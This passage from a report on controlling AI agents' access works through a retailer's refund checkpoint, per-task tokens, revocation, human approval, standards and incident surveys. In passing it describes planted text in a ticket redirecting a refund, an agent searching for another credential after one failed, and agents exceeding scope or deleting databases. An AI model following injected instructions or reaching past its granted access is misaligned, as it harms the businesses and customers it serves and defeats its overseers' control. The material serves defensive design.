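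The alternative is to decide about each call just before it takes effect. Suppose Dana asks the support agent to deal with the complaint about order 48213. The payment records show two charges of $84. The agent proposes a refund, and the checkpoint receives this request:

```
caller:   support-agent
user:     dana@retailer.example
task:     d-502
action:   refund
order:    48213
amount:   84.00
pay_to:   original card
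```

It then makes five checks:

| Part of the request | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Is this really the support agent? | The credential that secured the connection |
| User | May Dana issue refunds? | The retailer's staff permissions |
| Action | Does this task include refunds? | The record made when Dana started the task |
| Arguments | Does the order belong to the customer who wrote the ticket, and will the money go back to the card that paid? | The order database |
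| Amount | Is it within Dana's limit and no more than the duplicate charge? | The payment records |

None of the answers comes from the model. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that an agent can in effect choose its own identity if the checkpoint reads the caller's identity from a field that the agent's software fills in.

The $84 refund passes the checkpoint. If the model adds a zero and requests $840, the amount check fails. The arguments check fails if the model mixes up two customers' orders, or if planted text in the ticket directs the money to a different card. The checkpoint can block that redirected refund without recognising the text as an attack.

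But it can't detect every false claim. If a retailer refunds missing parcels up to $100 and a customer falsely reports one, the request passes every check, though a human clerk might believe the same lie.

The example also shows that permission to reach a payments API doesn't determine which payments are allowed. A refund of $84 and a refund of $8,400 can go to the same web address with the same token and differ only in the body of the request. A gateway that checks only the address and the token will treat them alike. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that for agents the important question is usually about details such as the amount, the recipient or the type of record.

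A published OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can include such details in the permission. But no standard explains how to turn "sort out this customer's complaint" into a list of permitted orders and amounts (Surapani et al.).

A checkpoint can also do more than allow or deny a call. Tallam lists six other responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. For the $840 request, the checkpoint could lower the amount to $84 or pass the decision to a supervisor. A refused agent may keep retrying where a person would read the error and stop. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore record one entry for each type of unrecognised action instead of one per attempt, so that an agent in a loop can't fill the log.

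### Seven requirements for authorisation

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and derived seven requirements for authorising agents. They present the requirements as a proposal for others to criticise, and use them to rate MCP with OAuth and Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for running agents.

| Requirement | What it means for the refund | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
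| Attribution | The request leads back to Dana through verified steps | Partial | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | Dana's permission specifies the action, the order and the time | Substantial | Partial |
| Narrowing | A second agent never receives more authority than the first had | None | None |
| Limits on combination | Permitted calls don't together reveal more than the task needs | None | None |
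| Validity in time | The permission ends when the task does, or when Dana cancels it | Substantial | Substantial |
| Enforcement at the call | An independent control can stop the refund before it happens | Substantial | Substantial |
| Tamper-resistant records | Nobody can secretly alter the history of the refund | Partial | Substantial |

The ratings are based on documentation, not tests of live systems. Even a "substantial" rating leaves gaps. For example, Bedrock Agents can attribute every call to the agent's role, but not to the person who made the request. An illustrative workflow across two companies, with no shared login system or logs, was rated "none" on all seven.

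For a small deployment, such as one agent with a fixed set of tools inside one company, Surapani and colleagues consider identity and enforcement essential and records important. The other four become more urgent when agents start passing work to each other.

### Limits on totals

A limit on each call does not limit the total. With a cap of $100 per refund, the support agent could still issue 40 refunds of $90, for a total of $3,600.

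The retailer can also limit the total amount the agent refunds each day. If the limit is $1,000, the checkpoint allows eleven refunds of $90, which come to $990, and refuses the twelfth. This requires a memory of earlier calls, which Tallam notes standard policy engines lack. The total also has to include every way the agent can issue money or credit. If the agent can issue store credit through the sales platform, and that platform applies a separate $1,000 limit, the agent can give out $2,000 a day.

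Refunds can also exceed a daily limit when requests arrive together. Suppose the day's refunds total $900 and two more requests arrive at once, each for $90. If the checkpoint reads the total for both before recording either, it will allow both, and the total will reach $1,080. Programmers can prevent this by making the checkpoint reserve each amount before approving it.

The unsolved problem that Surapani and colleagues describe concerns information, which is much harder to add up. They compare it to an old way of extracting secrets from databases. Suppose an agent may read salary totals for groups but not anyone's individual pay:

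- Total for the six people in customer support: $312,000
- Total for the same team without Dana: $260,000
- Difference: $52,000, which is Dana's salary

Each query is permitted, but together they reveal restricted information. Capping the number of queries doesn't help much, since two are enough to reveal it and a legitimate report might need twenty. The second figure could also come from a budget document in another system, whose checkpoint has no record of the first query.

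None of the mechanisms Surapani and colleagues reviewed restricts this kind of combination to what the task requires. Software can track which sources contributed to an answer, but not what the answer reveals. Tallam describes a cruder rule that blocks an agent from sending anything outside the company once it has read confidential material. That removes one of the three conditions for a leak, but the agent could still tell Dana's colleague what Dana earns.

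### Short-lived and per-task credentials

A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it. Credentials in Oswal and Cadeddu's system last only minutes, but a thief who copies one with five minutes left and sends 20 requests a second can still make 6,000 requests. Short-lived tokens therefore also need a narrow scope and a rate limit. Short lifetimes also do little to limit the agent's own mistakes, because the agent's software keeps fetching new tokens.

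A per-task credential is narrower. For the duplicate order, it might permit reading order 48213 and making one refund of at most $84. One way to issue it, based on a design that Surapani and colleagues describe, has four steps:

1. The platform checks which program is running and gives it an identity credential that opens no business system by itself.
2. Dana starts the task, and the server that issues tokens records what it may involve.
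3. The agent proposes the refund. The server compares the proposal with that record and issues a token for this refund only.
4. The token stops working after one use, or when Dana closes the ticket.

The last step ties the token's lifetime to the task, whereas most tokens expire after a fixed time. A one-hour token stays valid for 55 minutes after a five-minute task ends, and it expires halfway through a two-hour task.

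The second step is the difficult one because somebody has to decide what the task may involve. If a model decides this from the ticket, planted text could cause it to include too much, and the model would be helping to set its own permissions. The retailer could instead approve fixed templates for common tasks, although unusual complaints wouldn't fit them.

Current practice is a long way from this, since 40% of the developers in 1Password's survey give agents persistent access, as Help Net Security reported. Baron asked how often organisations rotate agents' credentials, meaning that they replace each one with a new one:

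| Rotation | Share |
|---|---|
| Continuously or at every use | 20% |
| Daily or weekly | 17% |
| Monthly or less often | 21% |
| Rarely or never | 9% |
| Unsure | 33% |

Among respondents who knew the answer, 55% rotate credentials at least weekly. The third who were unsure may include people at well-run companies who don't handle credentials, so their answer isn't evidence that those companies don't rotate them. But someone who doesn't know whether a leaked key still works will struggle to judge how urgent the leak is.

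### What companies use now

Baron also asked which safeguards apply to high-impact or sensitive actions, and respondents could choose several:

- Policy-based restrictions: 59%
- Human approval or review: 53%
- Logging and monitoring after the action only: 39%
- Checks while the agent runs: 32%

The first figure is hard to interpret because a "policy-based restriction" could be a rule enforced by software or written guidance for staff to be careful, and the two give very different protection against a misled model. The third figure is also puzzling. If 39% had only logging, all the policy restrictions and approvals would have to be among the other 61%. That is possible, but some respondents probably chose logging alongside other safeguards despite the word "only".

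In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security, only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks an agent's action when it exceeds its scope, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry. Respondents presumably took "scope" to mean the agent's intended job, since a system would normally refuse any request that the agent's token doesn't permit. If so, most organisations don't automatically block an agent from doing something outside its job when its permissions allow it. Requiring approval may still prevent the action, provided the agent has to wait for the answer.

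### Stopping an agent and removing its access

Stopping an agent means ending the program. Removing its access means making its credentials useless. Baron's respondents use both kinds of method to limit an agent's access:

| Method | Share | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent's identity | 49% | The program, and any other credentials it can find |
| Revoke active session tokens | 49% | The program, and its ability to request new tokens |
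| Shut down the computing environment it runs in | 42% | Valid tokens, including any copies elsewhere |
| Block further activity through workflow automation | 37% | Any activity outside that workflow |
| Change access policies in real time | 33% | Permissions that the change doesn't cover |
| Manual review and intervention only | 21% | Everything, until somebody acts |
| No clear method | 7% | Everything |

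In an emergency, the retailer would usually need to shut down the agent and revoke its token. Shutting down the agent doesn't stop a thief who already has the token, as in the Drift theft. If the retailer only revokes the token, the agent may look for another, as the one at PocketOS did when its first credential didn't work.

Disabling an identity is awkward when several programs share it. The retailer could stop a faulty support agent by disabling its identity, but doing so would also stop the script that updates addresses.

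Revocation can also take effect later than expected. Some APIs check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch before every action, so turning on the switch stops the agent at its next call. This works only for calls that go through the check, which has to be fast because every request waits for it.

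Cancelling a task may also fail to stop calls already in progress. If Dana cancels a task while a refund is under way, the payments service may complete it anyway. According to Surapani and colleagues, how to make cancellation reach second agents, stored data and pending calls is unresolved. Among Baron's respondents, 29% were very confident and another 35% were moderately confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, but they weren't asked whether they had ever tried.

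### What a human reviewer can catch

Human approval is useful only if the reviewer can tell a good request from a bad one. A prompt such as "Allow the agent to use the payments tool?" doesn't give the reviewer enough information to decide. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the action, the system, the arguments, the kinds of data involved, any content the agent read that influenced the request, and the limits of the agent's authority. The reviewer should also be able to edit or narrow the request, not just accept or refuse it.

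For the duplicate order, Dana might see: "Refund $84 to the original card for order 48213. Payment records show two charges of $84. The agent has read the customer's ticket." She can check that in seconds. The host software should take these values from the request and the payment records, because a tricked model could write a misleading summary. Her approval should apply only to that exact request, or the agent could refund $840 after she has agreed to $84.

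A person can review only a limited number of an agent's calls. An agent that handles 500 tickets a day with 20 calls each makes 10,000 calls, and approving them all at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours. If only refunds need approval and 50 tickets a day lead to one, a reviewer who spends a minute on each would need 50 minutes.

Surapani and colleagues warn that too many approval requests lead people to approve mechanically or to grant broad permissions that the system then remembers, while with too few, a request may come only after an irreversible step. This is plausible, but they don't measure how quickly attention declines, and they leave the right number of requests as an open research question.

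The retailer could measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by adding 20 test refunds with wrong amounts to a month's requests. If reviewers rejected 14 of them, their catch rate would be 70%, though with only 20 tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 85%. A 70% catch rate might be acceptable for $84 refunds, but not for deleting a database.

Surapani and colleagues propose involving human reviewers mostly after an automatic rule has refused a call, to confirm the refusal or grant a narrow exception. Reviewers then see fewer requests, and the call stays blocked if nobody answers.

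### The case against strict controls

Controls take engineering time to set up. In Baron's survey, 27% of respondents estimated that authentication for a typical agent takes four or more days of engineering work, while 17% said less than a day. At five days each, authentication for 40 agents would take 200 working days, not counting the time to write rules about amounts and recipients.

Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their design has operational drawbacks. Every action waits for the checkpoint, and every agent needs a companion program to handle its identity. If the checkpoint fails, the agents stop, because the system refuses any action it can't check. A checkpoint that works 99.9% of the time would still be down for almost nine hours a year.

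Expiring credentials can also cause failures. Help Net Security quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew.

Strict controls also block legitimate work, as Noyan's classifier did in about a fifth of the test tasks. Surapani and colleagues observe that a control that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test of attack resistance, and that studies almost always leave out wrongly refused requests.

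People may bypass a control they find too inconvenient, as the employee in NordLayer's second case did with a separate API token. 1Password's Jason Meller told Help Net Security that twenty years of trying to get people to slow down through security tools hasn't worked, and that the secure way has to become the easy way. Very strict rules could leave a company with more agents that its security team doesn't know about.

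The objection about speed is the weakest. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full check could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, a ticket with 20 calls would take two seconds longer, while the model probably needs at least 20 seconds for its own work. Tallam's test version decided each case in a few millionths of a second, although a real check would also have to look up facts such as the payment history.

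The engineering cost is a more serious objection, but one checkpoint can serve many agents, and not every action needs the same controls. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrowly scoped tokens and logging for low-risk reads, a check by the receiving system or a gateway for medium-risk operations, and human approval for payments, deletions, external messages and permission changes. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of respondents already let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and review the riskier ones. The retailer might reasonably apply the checkpoint to small refunds and ask Dana to approve only large ones.

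This doesn't answer the objection completely, because a company can misjudge which reads are low-risk. The operator of a tool server may also have to pay for detailed checks while much of the benefit goes to its customers. Surapani and colleagues say the same split slowed the adoption of email authentication.

### What the standards require

No published standard covers all seven requirements, and most of the documents that companies might follow are voluntary.

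Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July revision, makes authorisation optional, so a server can comply without requiring a token. Servers that support authorisation must check that each token was issued for them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids them from passing that token on to another service. A token for the retailer's ticketing server therefore shouldn't give access to its payments server. The protocol recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

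The July revision also describes how an agent's software can start with few permissions and request more. If a support agent has a token for reading orders and tries to make a refund, the server refuses and specifies the missing scope. The software then requests a new token that covers both the earlier scopes and the missing one. The agent's access can therefore grow as it works, and it may still have permission to make refunds when it starts the next ticket.

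These rules have no legal force. MCP is widely used, but its authorisation rules may not be, since fewer than one in ten of the open-source servers in the analysis mentioned earlier used OAuth. The rules depend on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft in August 2026.

**The Agent Control Standard.** This specification covers the moment of the call more directly. It became public on 27 May 2026, according to Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, who works for Pillar, one of the security companies behind it. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced on 2 September that the standard had been donated to it, so OWASP adopted the standard but didn't write it. (Microsoft has a separate *Agent Control Specification* with the same initials.)

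A draft of version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard requires the agent's software to consult a separate program at set points, including before each tool call. That program can allow the call, deny it, modify it, ask a person or defer the decision. Tracking where data came from is optional, so a product could meet the core requirements without recording that planted text led to a refund request. A company can use the separate program to enforce a refund limit, but it has to set the limit itself. Adoption is voluntary, and OWASP's announcement gives no figures for how many products use the standard.

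The February 2026 NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues was published for comment and sets no requirements. According to Surapani and colleagues, it identifies gaps in authentication and record-keeping and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It covers audits in general terms and doesn't specify how to authorise a tool call.

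**The EU AI Act** is binding law, but its requirements for automatic logging and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or essential services. A support agent that refunds duplicate orders would probably fall outside that class. The Act requires that people can monitor and interrupt high-risk systems, but lets companies decide how.

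## How often agent access leads to harm

Whether strict controls are worthwhile depends partly on how often agents do harm without them. The results of four recent surveys vary widely. The Cloud Security Alliance ran two of them. Its *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), which Token Security paid for, reports that 65% of respondents had an agent-related incident in the past year. Its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the agent security company Zenity paid for, reports 47%. Atwell reports 33% for 1Password, and Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing APIs and agents, reports 88%.

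| Sponsor | Asked in | Respondents | What they reported | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | "a security incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow" | 12 months | 65% |
| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | "a security incident involving an AI agent" | 12 months | 47% |
| 1Password | May and June 2026 | Developers who use agents, within a sample of 1,000 | "A security incident or breach from overprivileged non-human identities" | None given | 33% |
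| Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 technology executives | "experienced or suspected an AI agent-related security or data privacy incident" | 12 months | 88% |

1Password's row gives the answer option that respondents selected. The other three rows give the publishers' descriptions of their results, which may differ slightly from the wording of the questionnaires. Token Security's description comes from Simko's (2026) post on the company's blog, *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*.

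### Why the rates differ

Gravitee's figure is the highest at least partly because it includes suspected incidents. An executive who suspected an agent of leaking something but never confirmed it counts the same as one whose agent deleted a database. Gravitee's examples also include agents that acted on outdated information, which many security teams would call an error rather than a security incident.

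A later release, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), describes the survey's respondents. The polling company Opinion Matters questioned 500 people in the US and 250 in the UK, all of them technology chiefs, engineering vice-presidents or heads of platforms at firms with at least 250 staff. But this release omits the word "suspected" and refers to incidents "caused by autonomous systems", so anyone who read only this release would think that all of the incidents had been confirmed.

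1Password's figure is the lowest, but it may include incidents that had nothing to do with AI, because a non-human identity is any account or key that software uses. A nightly script whose password grants too much access would qualify. The question also had no time limit. The 33% covers only developers who use agents, and the share among all 1,000 respondents was 27%.

1Password also asked more directly about agents. Among developers who use them, 28% had seen inaccurate outputs, 20% disrupted workflows, and 19% data leaks or privacy issues. The 19% is probably a better guide to leaks involving agents, although developers may not know about leaks elsewhere in their company.

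The 18-point rise between the Cloud Security Alliance's two surveys is harder to explain. Both were online surveys of IT and security professionals, conducted two to four months apart, and the 12-month periods they covered overlap by at least eight months, so growth in the use of agents can't easily explain the rise. The phrase "autonomous workflow" may explain some of it, since respondents could apply it to automation that involves no language model. The two groups of respondents may also have differed in ways not reflected in their job titles.

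In Zenity's survey, more organisations had scope violations than incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a scope violation as an agent going beyond its intended task, authority or access. Such a violation may be embarrassing but isn't necessarily harmful. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers emails one of them to request a quote.

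53% of respondents said agents occasionally or sometimes exceed their permissions, and 8% said they never do. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, calls violations routine for nine in ten organisations, apparently by counting everyone who didn't answer "never". If the questionnaire offered "rarely" and "don't know", his figure includes anyone who chose them.

The surveys may also miss incidents, because companies can only report the ones they detect. Only 16% of respondents in Zenity's survey were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence.

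### What the incidents did

Token Security's survey also asked what the incidents had led to. The Paypers makes clear that the resulting percentages cover only organisations that reported an incident, about 272 of the 418. Multiplying each by 0.65 gives the share of all respondents:

| Consequence | Organisations with an incident | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure or mishandling of sensitive data | 61% | 40% |
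| Disruption to operations | 43% | 28% |
| Incorrect or unintended actions in business processes | 41% | 27% |
| Direct or indirect financial costs | 35% | 23% |
| Delays to services | 31% | 20% |

Among all respondents, fewer than one in four reported financial losses and four in ten reported data exposure. Simko gives higher figures, one in three and six in ten, and applies them to enterprises in general, although they cover only some of the respondents.

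The categories are also broad. "Indirect" costs could include the hours staff spent investigating, so the 35% may include companies that neither lost money to fraud nor had to pay customers. The percentages don't measure how many records an agent exposed or how long a disruption lasted.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that every organisation with an incident experienced some real effect on its business. This is odd, because NIST's definition of an incident includes events that do no damage. Among 272 organisations, a few should have had only a harmless incident, such as a token that appeared in a log but was never misused. Respondents may have counted only events that did damage, or the survey's wording may have led them to name a consequence. If they counted only damaging events, the 65% figure understates incidents by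 NIST's definition but is closer to a rate of harm.

### Sampling error and bias

If the 418 respondents were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for the 65% would be:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 418) ≈ 0.046

The margin of error for the 65% figure is 4.6 points either way, a range of about 60% to 70%. Zenity's 47% has the same margin, and the difference between the two figures has a margin of about 6.5 points. Chance alone would therefore very rarely produce a gap of 18 points.

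But the respondents were not a random sample. They chose to fill in an online survey about AI agents, and someone whose company has just had trouble with an agent may be more likely to do so. If 40% of organisations had an incident, and people at those organisations were 2.8 times as likely to respond, there would be 112 responses from them (40 × 2.8) for every 60 from the rest, and the survey would show a rate of 112 ÷ 172 = 65%.

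Collecting more answers wouldn't remove this bias. With 10,000 respondents, the margin of error would shrink to less than one percentage point, but the survey would still report 65% when the true rate is 40%. Researchers can adjust a sample that contains too many large companies because they know how many large companies exist, but they can't adjust for this bias because they don't know how many of the people who ignored the survey had an incident. A survey could instead underestimate the rate if people who had an embarrassing incident prefer not to discuss it.

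All four sponsors sell products that companies might buy after reading about incidents, so a high incident rate helps their sales more than a low one. Token Security and Zenity also helped write the questionnaires, though the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Even if nobody invents results, a sponsor can influence what counts as an incident and which findings lead the announcement. This influence would fairly clearly push reported incident rates up, but the size of the effect is unknown.

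### Counts of public cases

Channel Dive reports that StackGen, an operations software company, analysed almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine cases since last year in which agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems. Because this count comes from documented cases, it does not rely on survey respondents' impressions.

Deletions by agents account for nine of StackGen's 180,000 records, which is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. This figure does not measure the risk that an agent will destroy something, because the records cover security, privacy and operational incidents, only one in ten of which involved AI. If ordinary software had failed twice as often, the figure would fall to about one in 40,000 even though agents were no safer.

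Calculating a risk rate requires counting the opportunities for harm, including those in which nothing happened. Nine deletions would be about one per 1,100 agents if 10,000 agents had permission to delete live systems during the period, but about one per 111,000 if a million did. StackGen's records can't show which is closer. Its finding that AI incidents have increased sixfold in three years has the same problem, because the use of AI has also grown greatly.

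The figure of nine is also uncertain. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents of real-world damage. At least 65 of them involved deleted data or destroyed code, though the text gives 65 deletions and the chart gives 69. Cyera started with 7,246 cases from the AI Incident Database and other public sources. NHI Mgmt Group reports that 344 of them were verified as damage by agents relevant to businesses.

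Both totals may be right by their own rules. For example, an agent that wipes a developer's unsaved code has destroyed code but not a live system. Anyone who uses either number needs to know which cases the researchers looked for, where they looked, and how they decided what to include.

Both depend on someone making the event public. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Because the database collects news reports, greater press interest in AI can raise its totals even if harm hasn't increased. MIT, which uses a language model to classify the database's reports, also warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

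The missing cases probably include many ordinary ones. If the retailer's agent deletes 300 orders and the IT department restores them from a backup within an hour, no newspaper will report it. If the agent was using Dana's account, the retailer may record the deletion as Dana's mistake. A database might also list the theft of an agent's token as an ordinary break-in. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require incident reports, but they apply mainly to AI developers and cover only certain incidents.

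Public databases can also contain entries that aren't incidents. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) is an entry about a report in which 32% of organisations had API-related breaches. According to the entry's explanation, the underlying article describes no specific AI incident, so a count of the database's entries would include a survey as an incident.

### IBM's access-control figures

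IBM's annual breach study has run for much longer than the agent surveys, but it can't supply an incident rate either, because all 602 organisations in it had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records. The study would not count an incident in which an agent deleted a database without exposing any records.

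The study's percentages for AI breaches and access controls don't all have the same denominator:

- More than 20% of the 602 organisations reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications, according to IBM (2026).
- Of those organisations, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). That is about 110 organisations.
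- Only 40% of organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data.

The 92% therefore doesn't mean that 92% of companies lack access controls, or that a company without them has a 92% chance of a breach. Nor does the 20% count agents, because an attack on a simple chatbot would qualify. (IBM's headline that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled" concerns attackers who used AI, for example to imitate somebody's voice.)

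The figures suggest a link between missing controls and AI breaches. If 60% of all the companies lacked controls, and 92% of the fifth that had an AI breach lacked them, then about 52% of the rest did too. But the 92% comes from a question about "proper" controls, and a company that has just had a breach is likely to conclude that its controls weren't proper. The 52% also includes companies with little AI to protect or attack.

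In the previous year's study, 13% of organisations reported a breach of AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls, according to IBM (2025). The rise to more than 20% means AI was the target at a larger share of the companies that had a breach. It doesn't show whether breaches became more common per AI system, because the number of systems in use also grew.

### Agents compared with other software

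Companies also report many breaches that are not specifically linked to agents. According to Security Management (2026), a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders by the security company Sophos found that 71% of organisations had at least one identity-related breach, such as an intruder using a stolen password, in 12 months. The figure in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) is nine in ten. Some of these breaches may have involved agents, but rates of 47% or 65% for agents are not unusual in this kind of survey.

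Sophos (2026) also reports that weak management of non-human identities contributed to 41% of identity breaches. If each organisation described one breach, that is 29% of all organisations (0.71 × 0.41), close to the 27% of 1Password's respondents who reported incidents from overprivileged non-human identities. The questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if 1Password's figure mostly reflected old problems with service accounts and keys.

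None of this shows whether an agent is riskier than other software with the same permissions, the question raised by Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused its outage. Answering it requires comparing an agent with other software given the same task and permissions.

Suppose the retailer has a fixed script that can also deal with duplicate charges. Whenever an order has two identical payments, the script refunds one. The retailer gives the script and the agent the same permissions, assigns each ticket about a duplicate charge to one or the other at random, and counts wrong refunds and other harmful actions. The results below are invented:

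| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Calls per ticket | 4 | 20 |
| Total calls | 400,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harmful actions | 10 | 30 |
| Harmful actions per million calls | 25 | 15 |
| Harmful actions per 100,000 tickets | 10 | 30 |

The agent looks safer per call but three times as dangerous per ticket. The rate per ticket matters more to the retailer, which wants to resolve complaints regardless of how many calls that takes. A rate per agent would be different again, since one agent might handle ten tickets a day and another 500. The retailer would also need to record how serious each action was, or a wrong refund of $5 would count as much as a deleted database.

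A fair test would include tickets with planted instructions, about as many as the retailer receives. The script wouldn't follow any of those instructions, because it never interprets the text. For complaints that no script can handle, the retailer would have to compare the agent with clerks instead.

The main obstacle is that serious errors are rare. If the script caused harm in one ticket in 10,000 and the agent in two in 10,000, the retailer would need about 235,000 tickets for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 500 suitable tickets a day, that would take more than two and a half years, and the retailer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. A large ticketing platform could collect that many tickets in a few days.

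### Broad and narrow permissions

Teleport, which sells identity and access software, comes closest to testing whether giving AI broader permissions leads to more security incidents. In December 2025, Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders for the company. Teleport (2026) reports that 59% had experienced or strongly suspected an AI-related security incident. The rate was 76% at organisations with over-privileged AI systems and 17% at those that gave AI only the access its task required.

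The 59-point gap is too large to be a sampling accident. If every organisation was in one of the two groups, the overall rate of 59% implies that about 71% were in the first and 29%, or about 60 organisations, were in the second. The 17% would then represent only about ten organisations, with a margin of error of nearly ten points, but the gap would still be about 50 points even at the edge of that range.

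It is much less clear that broad permissions caused the difference. Teleport's release reports no adjustment for the number of AI systems each organisation runs. Suppose every system has a 1% chance per year of causing a reported incident, whatever its permissions. An organisation with 142 systems would have a 76% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.99¹⁴²), and one with 19 would have a 17% chance. If companies with more AI systems also tend to grant broader access, perhaps because nobody has time to restrict each system, the survey could produce exactly these results even if permissions had no effect.

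Another Teleport finding, from its *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey*, suggests that something like this is happening. The incident rate was 72% among organisations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% among the rest. Confident companies have probably deployed more AI and so had more opportunities for an incident, though confidence might also make them careless.

Better detection could produce the same pattern. A company that regularly examines its AI systems will find both excessive permissions and incidents, while one that never looks may sincerely report neither. Hindsight matters too, because an incident often reveals that a system had more access than anyone realised, and the company then calls the system over-privileged.

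Teleport's survey also used loose categories. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, "AI in infrastructure" included compliance automation and machine-to-machine communication as well as agents. Teleport asked respondents whether AI systems get more access than a person would for the same task, so the survey compares AI with people and not with other software.

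Narrower permissions very probably reduce harm, because an agent can't delete a database if none of its usable credentials allows it, but Teleport's survey can't show by how much. A company with 200 agents could measure the effect by narrowing the permissions of 100 of them, chosen at random, and monitoring all 200 equally closely for a year. Company size and detection would then affect both groups alike. The company would also need to count the legitimate tasks that the narrower permissions blocked.
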